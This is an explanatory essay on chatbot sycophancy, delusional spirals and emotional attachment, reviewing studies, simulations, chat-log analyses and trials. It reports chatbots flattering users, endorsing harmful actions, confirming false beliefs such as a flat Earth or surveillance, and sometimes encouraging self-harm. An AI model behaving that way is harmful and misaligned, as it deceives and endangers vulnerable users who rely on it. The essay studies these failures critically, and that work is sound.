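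Suppose people show a chatbot flawed business plans. Before training, it praises the plan 20% of the time and points out the flaw 80% of the time, so the odds of praise are 0.25. Praise receives 0.5 more reward than pointing out the flaw, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises them to 1.85, so the chatbot now praises the plan about 65% of the time.

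A reward difference of 0.5 is small. Under the usual method of fitting the scoring model, it means that raters who see both answers choose the agreeable one 62% of the time. Yet this preference more than triples the rate of agreement here. With β at 0.5, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, agreement would reach only 40%, and with β at 0.125 it would reach 93%.

These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula. But the formula shows that sycophancy isn't inevitable. If the honest answer received 0.5 more reward instead, the same training would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%. Whether training increases sycophancy therefore depends largely on which answers the scoring model rewards in practice.

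Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested whether a scoring model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would also favour bad ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad replies, for example by asking the chatbot to confirm a doubtful claim, and generated 32 replies to each. Picking the highest-scoring replies neither reduced the share of bad ones nor increased it much. Developers can apparently train a scoring model that does little to favour bad replies, but this one did not discourage them either.

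The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it was too flattering. A BBC headline cited by Cheng and colleagues called the update "dangerously" sycophantic. OpenAI later said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, which records only whether a user likes a reply at the time.

### What agreeable advice does to people's judgement

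Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

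The paper's summary figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. This must mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The Decoder quotes a typical case, in which someone asks whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

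The researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States to test how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to do one or the other. The table shows how answers differed between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism.

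| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or to an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation of eight turns | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Similarly, when participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement.

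These are large effects for a single conversation, but they compare endorsement with criticism rather than with no advice, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the imagined conflicts, the criticism was better advice, since outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer. The experiments also measured intentions immediately afterwards, and people don't always make the apologies they intend to.

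Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". When told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less, but the reply shifted their judgement just as much. The effect also held across personalities, demographic groups and levels of familiarity with AI, so it isn't confined to unusually gullible people.

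One likely reason is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. The user hears only her own account, endorsed by the AI. She also becomes less inclined to contact the person she quarrelled with, who is usually best placed to correct that account.

### Warm models make more mistakes

The warm or neutral style of the replies had no significant effect on participants' judgement. The researchers changed only the style and kept the advice the same, so this result does not show that warmer models are harmless. Training a model to be warmer may also change its advice.

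Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They took replies from real conversations, rewrote them in a warmer style with the same content, and trained each model on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

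The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia, an average of 7.4. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and a press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describes warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate. Those larger figures presumably come from particular combinations of model and question, so the average is a better guide to the typical effect.

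The difference between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user said:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user says she is feeling down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm model sympathises and tells her she is right.

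Any additional training can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors in the warm models. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in general knowledge for the smallest one, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

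Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models pick up this trade-off from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. The researchers trained for warmth alone, so their results don't prove that a warm chatbot must be inaccurate. A company could reward warmth and accuracy together. With enough examples, a model could presumably learn to correct people kindly, as a doctor can when a patient is wrong about her medicine.

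### How agreement can build into a delusion

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user holds it firmly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine, and he cut ties with his family.

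Chandra and colleagues (a different team from the one that surveyed people with mental health problems) built a mathematical model to test whether even a perfect reasoner could be led this far. The simulated user is unsure about some claim, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each side. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports on one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever would best support the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.

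The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot is impartial. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular, but if chance evidence leads her to favour the false claim, she states it more often, the chatbot gives her more support for it, and she becomes more confident in it.

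The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user started each conversation 50% sure of the falsehood, and the researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% of rounds, the rate was clearly higher than with the impartial one.

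A chatbot can have this effect without saying anything false. Suppose the woman with heart failure starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that her diuretic does her more harm than good. The chatbot tells her true things about the drug's drawbacks, such as that it can disturb sleep. Suppose also that each such fact is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the drug is bad for her as if it is good for her, the ratio Chandra and colleagues used. Each fact then multiplies her odds that the drug does more harm than good by 1.5, so ten facts multiply them by about 58. Her odds go from 9 to 1 against to about 6.4 to 1 in favour, and her belief rises from 10% to about 86%.

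She mistakenly treated the ten facts as a fair sample. If the drug is good for her, ten facts picked at random would on average include six for it and four against, and her belief would fall to about 5%.

How much she should discount the facts depends on how many the chatbot could choose from. In Chandra and colleagues' set-up, it chooses each fact from two. It can find a critical one 84% of the time if the drug is bad and 64% of the time if it is good, so each critical fact should multiply her odds that the drug is bad by only about 1.3, and ten should raise her belief from 10% to 63%. If the chatbot chose each fact from ten, it would almost always find a critical one either way, and her belief should stay very close to 10%. On almost any subject, a real chatbot has far more than ten facts to choose from.

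### How two remedies fare in the simulation

Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies in their simulation. One restricted the chatbot to true statements, much as a developer might require it to cite sources. This made spirals less common, but they still increased with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which truths to report.

The other remedy is to warn the user that chatbots may be sycophantic. The warned user estimates both how sycophantic the chatbot is and whether the claim is true. The warning greatly reduced the rate of spirals, but the rate stayed above that for an impartial chatbot when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, the rate began to fall because sycophancy is easier to detect when a chatbot nearly always agrees. Moderate sycophancy is more dangerous to a wary user because the chatbot is informative often enough to keep some of her trust.

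Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. A truthful sycophant misled the warned user more often than one that could invent evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery. Real cases also suggest that suspecting flattery is not always enough to stop a spiral. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept spiralling.

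The simulation shows that good reasoning is not a complete defence, but it doesn't measure how often real people spiral. The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot. Most people also have friends, newspapers and perhaps a doctor, which would keep many of them from spiralling. On the other hand, real people reason less well than the simulated user. The simulation also suggests why isolation matters so much, since someone who has stopped talking to her family is closer to the simulated user's position.

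### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied real spirals using 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose relatives reported it. The team listed 28 things a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had a language model label the messages. The model agreed with the majority of human labellers on 78% of the 560 decisions the researchers checked.

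The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages in the logs that showed any sign of sycophancy, over 70% and over 80%. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by telling one user that his insight could be worth billions. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Conversations lasted about twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

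Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. In response, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. In most places, the paper gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged these thoughts as a third, but in one passage it gives 17%. The lower figure may be a slip, since it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

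This sample can't show how common spirals are. Everyone in it had reported harm, and many came from a support group or had already spoken to the press. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. With this selection, every case would involve a spiral whether spirals affected one user in a hundred or one in ten million. The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots may praise contented users just as lavishly, which would make flattery a weaker explanation for why these 19 people came to harm.

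### How often Claude conversations could distort beliefs

Sharma and colleagues instead took a random sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They had a language model rate the conversations on measures including "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. The potential counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The model rated it severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases.

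These conversations went wrong in a way that resembles Chandra and colleagues' simulation. In the moderate and severe cases examined more closely, the most common problem was Claude validating what users already believed, and Claude rarely invented claims outright. Users typically sought validation, received it and built on it, and most of the conversations escalated. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

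A potentially harmful conversation may do no harm, because the user may ignore a foolish reply or be writing fiction. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief seldom come back to report it. But errors by the rating model could also inflate the figure. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would amount to 0.05% of the sample. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the results may not apply to other companies' chatbots.

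These figures also can't be converted into a share of users, because the study of Claude rated each conversation separately and could not follow anyone from one day to the next. The people in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 250 conversations each, so one person's spiral could account for hundreds of severe conversations. A spiral could also develop so gradually that no single conversation looks severe.

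In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. But users gave below-average ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, and they often expressed regret. People can regret a message they sent to an ex-partner, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually thinks the chatbot has helped her. If a company trains on these ratings, it rewards the chatbot for misleading people who don't know they have been misled.

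### Whether chatbots cause delusions

People who become delusional may turn to chatbots because they are already unwell. Delusions have long incorporated new technology, and Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Someone in the early stages of psychosis might easily spend all night talking to a chatbot, and the logs would look much the same whether or not the chatbot had caused the illness.

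Chatbots have so many users that some will inevitably become delusional for unrelated reasons. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If 1 in 10,000 of them became delusional each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 80,000 people, many of whom would have talked to ChatGPT about their beliefs. By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, a number that could occur even if chatbots caused none of them.

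There is also evidence that chatbots contribute to delusions. Torres had no history of mental illness, though his ketamine use complicates the case. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to agreeable or critical replies, so a tendency to seek out flattery can't explain their participants' growing certainty. That certainty concerned everyday quarrels, though, which are much less extreme than believing in a false universe. Some psychological accounts of psychosis hold that an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion when other people validate it than when they question it. If so, a chatbot that validates ideas at any hour is a plausible risk.

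The clinical evidence is thin. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. These patients were already under psychiatric care, so the review is consistent with the view that chatbots can worsen an existing illness, but it provides little evidence about whether they can make a healthy person ill. Case notes also record only what patients mention and doctors write down, so they probably miss some cases and include others in which the chatbot was incidental.

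Chatbots probably worsen some delusions, but how often they start one is unknown. Worsening a delusion still counts as harm by the standard described earlier, since a woman who would have had a passing suspicion is worse off with a fixed belief that she acts on. The difference between starting and worsening a delusion matters more for prevention. If chatbots only attract people who are already unwell, making the chatbots less agreeable won't reduce the number of cases. A fall in new cases after a company reduced sycophancy would be good evidence that the chatbot had been contributing. Companies hold many of the records needed to check this, and Moore and colleagues urge them to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers.

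### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Sycophancy fell between two generations of ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in October 2025. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations, and two research assistants graded each reply. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, on a measure that gives stronger instances more weight. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials and then suggested adding a fake official denial.

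GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and flattered the user more often than it challenged her. It got better at suggesting outside help as a conversation went on, whereas GPT-4o did this mostly near the start. But when the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, while still typing, GPT-5 accepted the story. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in their participants' conversations with GPT-5, but had too few of these conversations to compare it with GPT-4o.

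The audit covered only 56 conversations with a simulated user, and both models are now old. Researchers usually test a model through a programming interface rather than the chat window, and OpenAI offers one that is meant to match ChatGPT. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through this interface as in the chat window. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the interface, but by October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. A reassuring result from one month may therefore not describe the chatbot that people use the next.

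### Effects of warmth, fluency and memory on expected harm

Warmth mainly raises q, the chance that a conversation goes wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes, especially when users were sad or already held a false belief, and these are the users who most need an honest answer. Flattery probably also raises N, because people are more willing to return to a chatbot that takes their side. For slow harms, however, N should count users, and the more important effect may then be that each user stays longer, which raises q with every additional week.

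Fluency mainly lowers c, the chance that someone catches the problem. When a chatbot gives a clear, well-organised case for what the user already thinks, she has little reason to look for opposing arguments. Checking each statement may not help, because all of them may be true. She would have to ask what the chatbot left out, or ask the question again from the opposite point of view.

The effect of memory is the least certain, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test it. Without memory, a user with an elaborate theory has to explain it again each time and may get a more sceptical reply. If the chatbot remembers the theory and treats it as settled, the belief can keep growing, which raises both q and s, the severity of the harm. Memory could also raise c, since a chatbot with access to a month of conversations could detect that a user's claims are escalating and that she has stopped mentioning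 her friends. Developers would have to build the chatbot to look for such changes and to respond with something other than more agreement.

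## Emotional attachment to chatbots and dependence on them

People may grow so attached to a chatbot that they see less of other people, or suffer badly when the company changes or withdraws it. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't flatter or mislead them. Many attachments are harmless or comforting, though, so attachment alone doesn't count as a harm.

Using chatbots for company is already common. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before starting a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

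### How attachment forms

When someone confides in a chatbot, they get a caring response, which makes it easier to confide again. Suppose a widower asks a chatbot how to cook for one and mentions that his wife used to do the cooking. The chatbot says it is sorry and asks what she liked to make, and he writes more in reply than he has said to anyone all week. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that human relationships also develop this way.

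If a user mentions that he is making a stew, a chatbot with a memory can ask the next evening how it turned out, and the exchange starts to feel like a relationship with a shared past. The chatbot is available at three in the morning and will discuss a subject for as long as he likes. Going back to it takes almost no effort, whereas ringing his brother means finding a good time and perhaps worrying about being a burden. If he spends his evenings with the chatbot instead, he may lose touch with people without deciding to.

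This account is plausible, but some steps have stronger evidence than others. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. (They are a different team from the one that collected the Replika excerpts.) People who used the platform more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and confided in it more. But people who confided more at the start did not use it more intensively a year later. Over a year, then, intensive use seems to lead to intimacy more than the reverse. Confiding might still bring people back from one day to the next, which two surveys a year apart can't detect.

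### Attachment, reliance and harmful dependence

A widower is attached to a chatbot if he would miss it. He relies on it emotionally if he turns to it for comfort or to manage his feelings. Nguyen and colleagues regard neither as a problem in itself. They call reliance "emotional overreliance" when it becomes increasingly intense or compulsive, excludes other people, or reduces the user's autonomy. (Overreliance usually means accepting a wrong answer.) The widower might reach this point if he couldn't stop opening the app at work, or if he let the chatbot decide whether he should forgive his brother.

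They treat relational harm separately, as damage caused by the relationship with the chatbot, such as distress or a neglected friendship. Dependence is harmful when emotional overreliance causes such damage. Time spent is therefore a poor test of harm. An hour a day may be fine for someone who also sees his friends, while ten minutes may be too much for someone who uses them to ask whether to leave his job.

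Nguyen and colleagues applied these definitions to 114 chat records donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They found at least one of 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the records, and visible harm in 10.5%. The 63.2% figure greatly overstates how many of these users were dependent, because the list of behaviours is broad. It includes treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which one user was counted as doing for asking about its "life as a spy". Only five records showed a user expressing that they had no need to talk to other people, and only one showed a compulsion to return.

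The figure for harm could be too low, because chat records show harm outside the chat, such as a cancelled dinner, only if the user mentions it. It could also be too high, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which the definitions were meant to separate from harm. The uneven spread of the behaviours is clearer, with five records containing 61% of all the user messages that showed any of them.

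### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, and varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, v, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state, h:

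h′ = h + λv

With λ at 1, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user. With λ at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. This method let the researchers adjust warmth in small steps, and users couldn't easily talk the chatbot out of the level that was set.

The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to one of five values of λ, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm settings (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0).

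| Participants' ratings | Warm minus cold (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Felt understood by and connected to the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Found it engaging | +7.4 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relied on it for advice and to discuss problems | +2.7 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Warmth made people more attached but had no measurable effect on their wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 and not significant. These results rule out all but small average effects of warmth over a month. Both groups used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

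The warm chatbots lost much of their appeal over the month. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, participants felt increasingly sad at the end of conversations, especially with the warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. But the sadness increased mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the increase may partly be an ordinary reaction to an ending.

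The researchers also looked for this pattern in individuals and found it in 23% of them. The published ratios imply rates of roughly 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold, formal one, or one extra person for every 23 who used the warm chatbot instead. Because the pattern was also common among people with a cold chatbot, it probably reflects much besides dependence. The effect was larger when a warm chatbot discussed personal topics, at one extra person in 11.

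Personal conversations did not improve emotional health. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who had discussed politics. A separate group had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The personal group ended up no worse than this group, while the political group ended up slightly better. This comparison suggests that the personal conversations did no harm either, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group.

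Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and the most effusive setting put people off. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as a model set to λ = 0.28, and models have been getting warmer. Preference training could explain this trend, because raters usually judge short exchanges, when warmth is most appealing.

### Voice and heavy use

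*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants, tested whether a chatbot with a human-sounding voice encourages more attachment than one that uses text. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

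Neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on any of these. An earlier version of the paper reported some advantages of voice over text, but the revised abstract does not. The study may have missed small effects, since only about 330 people used each kind of voice or text if the groups were equal. Unexpectedly, people disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice, perhaps because typing is more private, especially when other people are nearby.

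Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial did not show that the extra use caused these outcomes, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but participants decided how much extra time to spend with it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on her loneliness.

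### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Chatbots can make people feel better in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots improved mood slightly more than cold ones, by 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit declined over the month.

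The relief may not last. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, the students either texted another new student, chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

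Sam improved students' mood more than journalling did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of sympathy can't explain the result. Students were more likely to return empathy to a person than to Sam. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people feel less lonely when they can care for someone as well as receive care. Another possible explanation is that the human partner was a potential friend on the same campus. Students who texted a partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study.

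*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another randomised trial, which compared a companion chatbot with word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive by nature, although people may find a chatbot assigned by researchers less absorbing than one they choose and customise themselves.

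Chatbots can also help people reconnect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who talked to the AI about something unrelated. The widower might use a chatbot this way to work out how to start a conversation with his brother.

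The benefits could be larger for people with few chances to meet others. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, says that university students have many such chances and that AI companions might help more isolated groups, such as elderly adults. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. This is a correlation, so these people may have turned to chatbots because they were already struggling.

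Nguyen and colleagues note that some users also credit companion chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve serious attention, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Whether lonely people seek out chatbots

Suppose a quarter of adults are lonely and companion chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If 30% of lonely adults and 10% of other adults use them, half of users will be lonely, compared with about 21% of non-users. A survey taken at one time would show a strong link between chatbot use and loneliness, but only because lonely adults were more likely to use chatbots.

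Researchers can partly address this by following the same people over time. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, and feeling more isolated also tended to be followed by more chatbot use. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and of similar size.

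Folk and Dunn's result depends on the measure. They assessed emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn argues that a stable trait changes more slowly than a feeling, which could explain the difference. The simpler reading is that there is better evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier. The analysis was exploratory, and a life change such as moving to a new city could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

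Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the size of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing. Use of Character.AI at the start of their study did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. But people who used it one standard deviation more intensively at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two figures links each standard deviation of heavier use, through reduced in-person time, to wellbeing about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

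That is very little, and even the direction of causation is uncertain. The survey measured current chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so people might have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of their friends. Nearly two thirds of the original participants also did not complete the second survey. If people who came to depend on the platform were more or less likely than others to respond, the result could be misleading even after statistical corrections.

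Together, these studies make a large average effect on loneliness unlikely, but they would not detect serious harm to a small minority. If a warm chatbot lowered the wellbeing of 1 person in 100 by one standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error of Kirk and colleagues' trial. Worrying behaviour was unevenly spread in the donated chat records, which suggests that researchers should look for this kind of harm by recruiting heavy users or following people whose use is escalating.

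### Losing or changing a companion

Users who become attached to a chatbot are vulnerable to decisions they have no say in. Losing the chatbot can cause real grief even if it was never aware of anything. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described it as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

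After a month, Kirk and colleagues gave participants the choice of saying goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time. Of those who had used one for the month, 44% did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had had only one conversation, which suggests they were not just being polite, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups. Most people did not feel worse afterwards, but 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot did, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other settings. Saying goodbye to an unresponsive chatbot may therefore hurt more than not saying goodbye at all.

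A companion chatbot can also seem to disappear briefly while the service is still running. In one of the donated records, a user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and the chatbot asked for the user's name. The user angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. Someone with no attachment to the chatbot might have found the mistake funny.

### How companions respond to distress

People who rely on a chatbot for support sometimes turn to it in a crisis. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how three systems reply when this happens. They used chat records donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and conversations that 110 participants had weekly with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, over four weeks. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types.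 The researchers then estimated how likely each system was to give each type of reply in each state.

When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 mostly offered advice and practical help, doing so 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika mainly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no consistent approach, probably because its users talk to many different characters. It validated users' feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1, but its replies were also 17 points more likely to fit none of the other categories. The samples differ in how people joined and what they wanted to discuss, so these gaps may not reflect the systems alone.

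Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 also became less likely to respond to internal distress with a follow-up question, by about 8 percentage points a week. It became more likely to set a boundary, push back or refer the user to outside help, by nearly 4 points a week, though very little of this was pushing back. The mix of user states stayed about the same from week to week, so a change in how often people expressed distress doesn't explain the shift.

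Chu and colleagues see this as a gradual withdrawal from helping someone think through distress. That may be too harsh, because the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and so might have needed fewer questions, and referring a distressed person to someone else can be the right response. The audit did not measure whether users fared better or worse. An exploratory finding is more worrying, if it holds up. When something external had caused people's distress, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of those with higher scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness.

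### How many users show signs of crisis or attachment

Developers can see patterns across far more conversations than outside researchers can. In October 2025, OpenAI published initial estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and Platformer converted them into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
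|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These figures include people who showed signs of trouble, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and it warns that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

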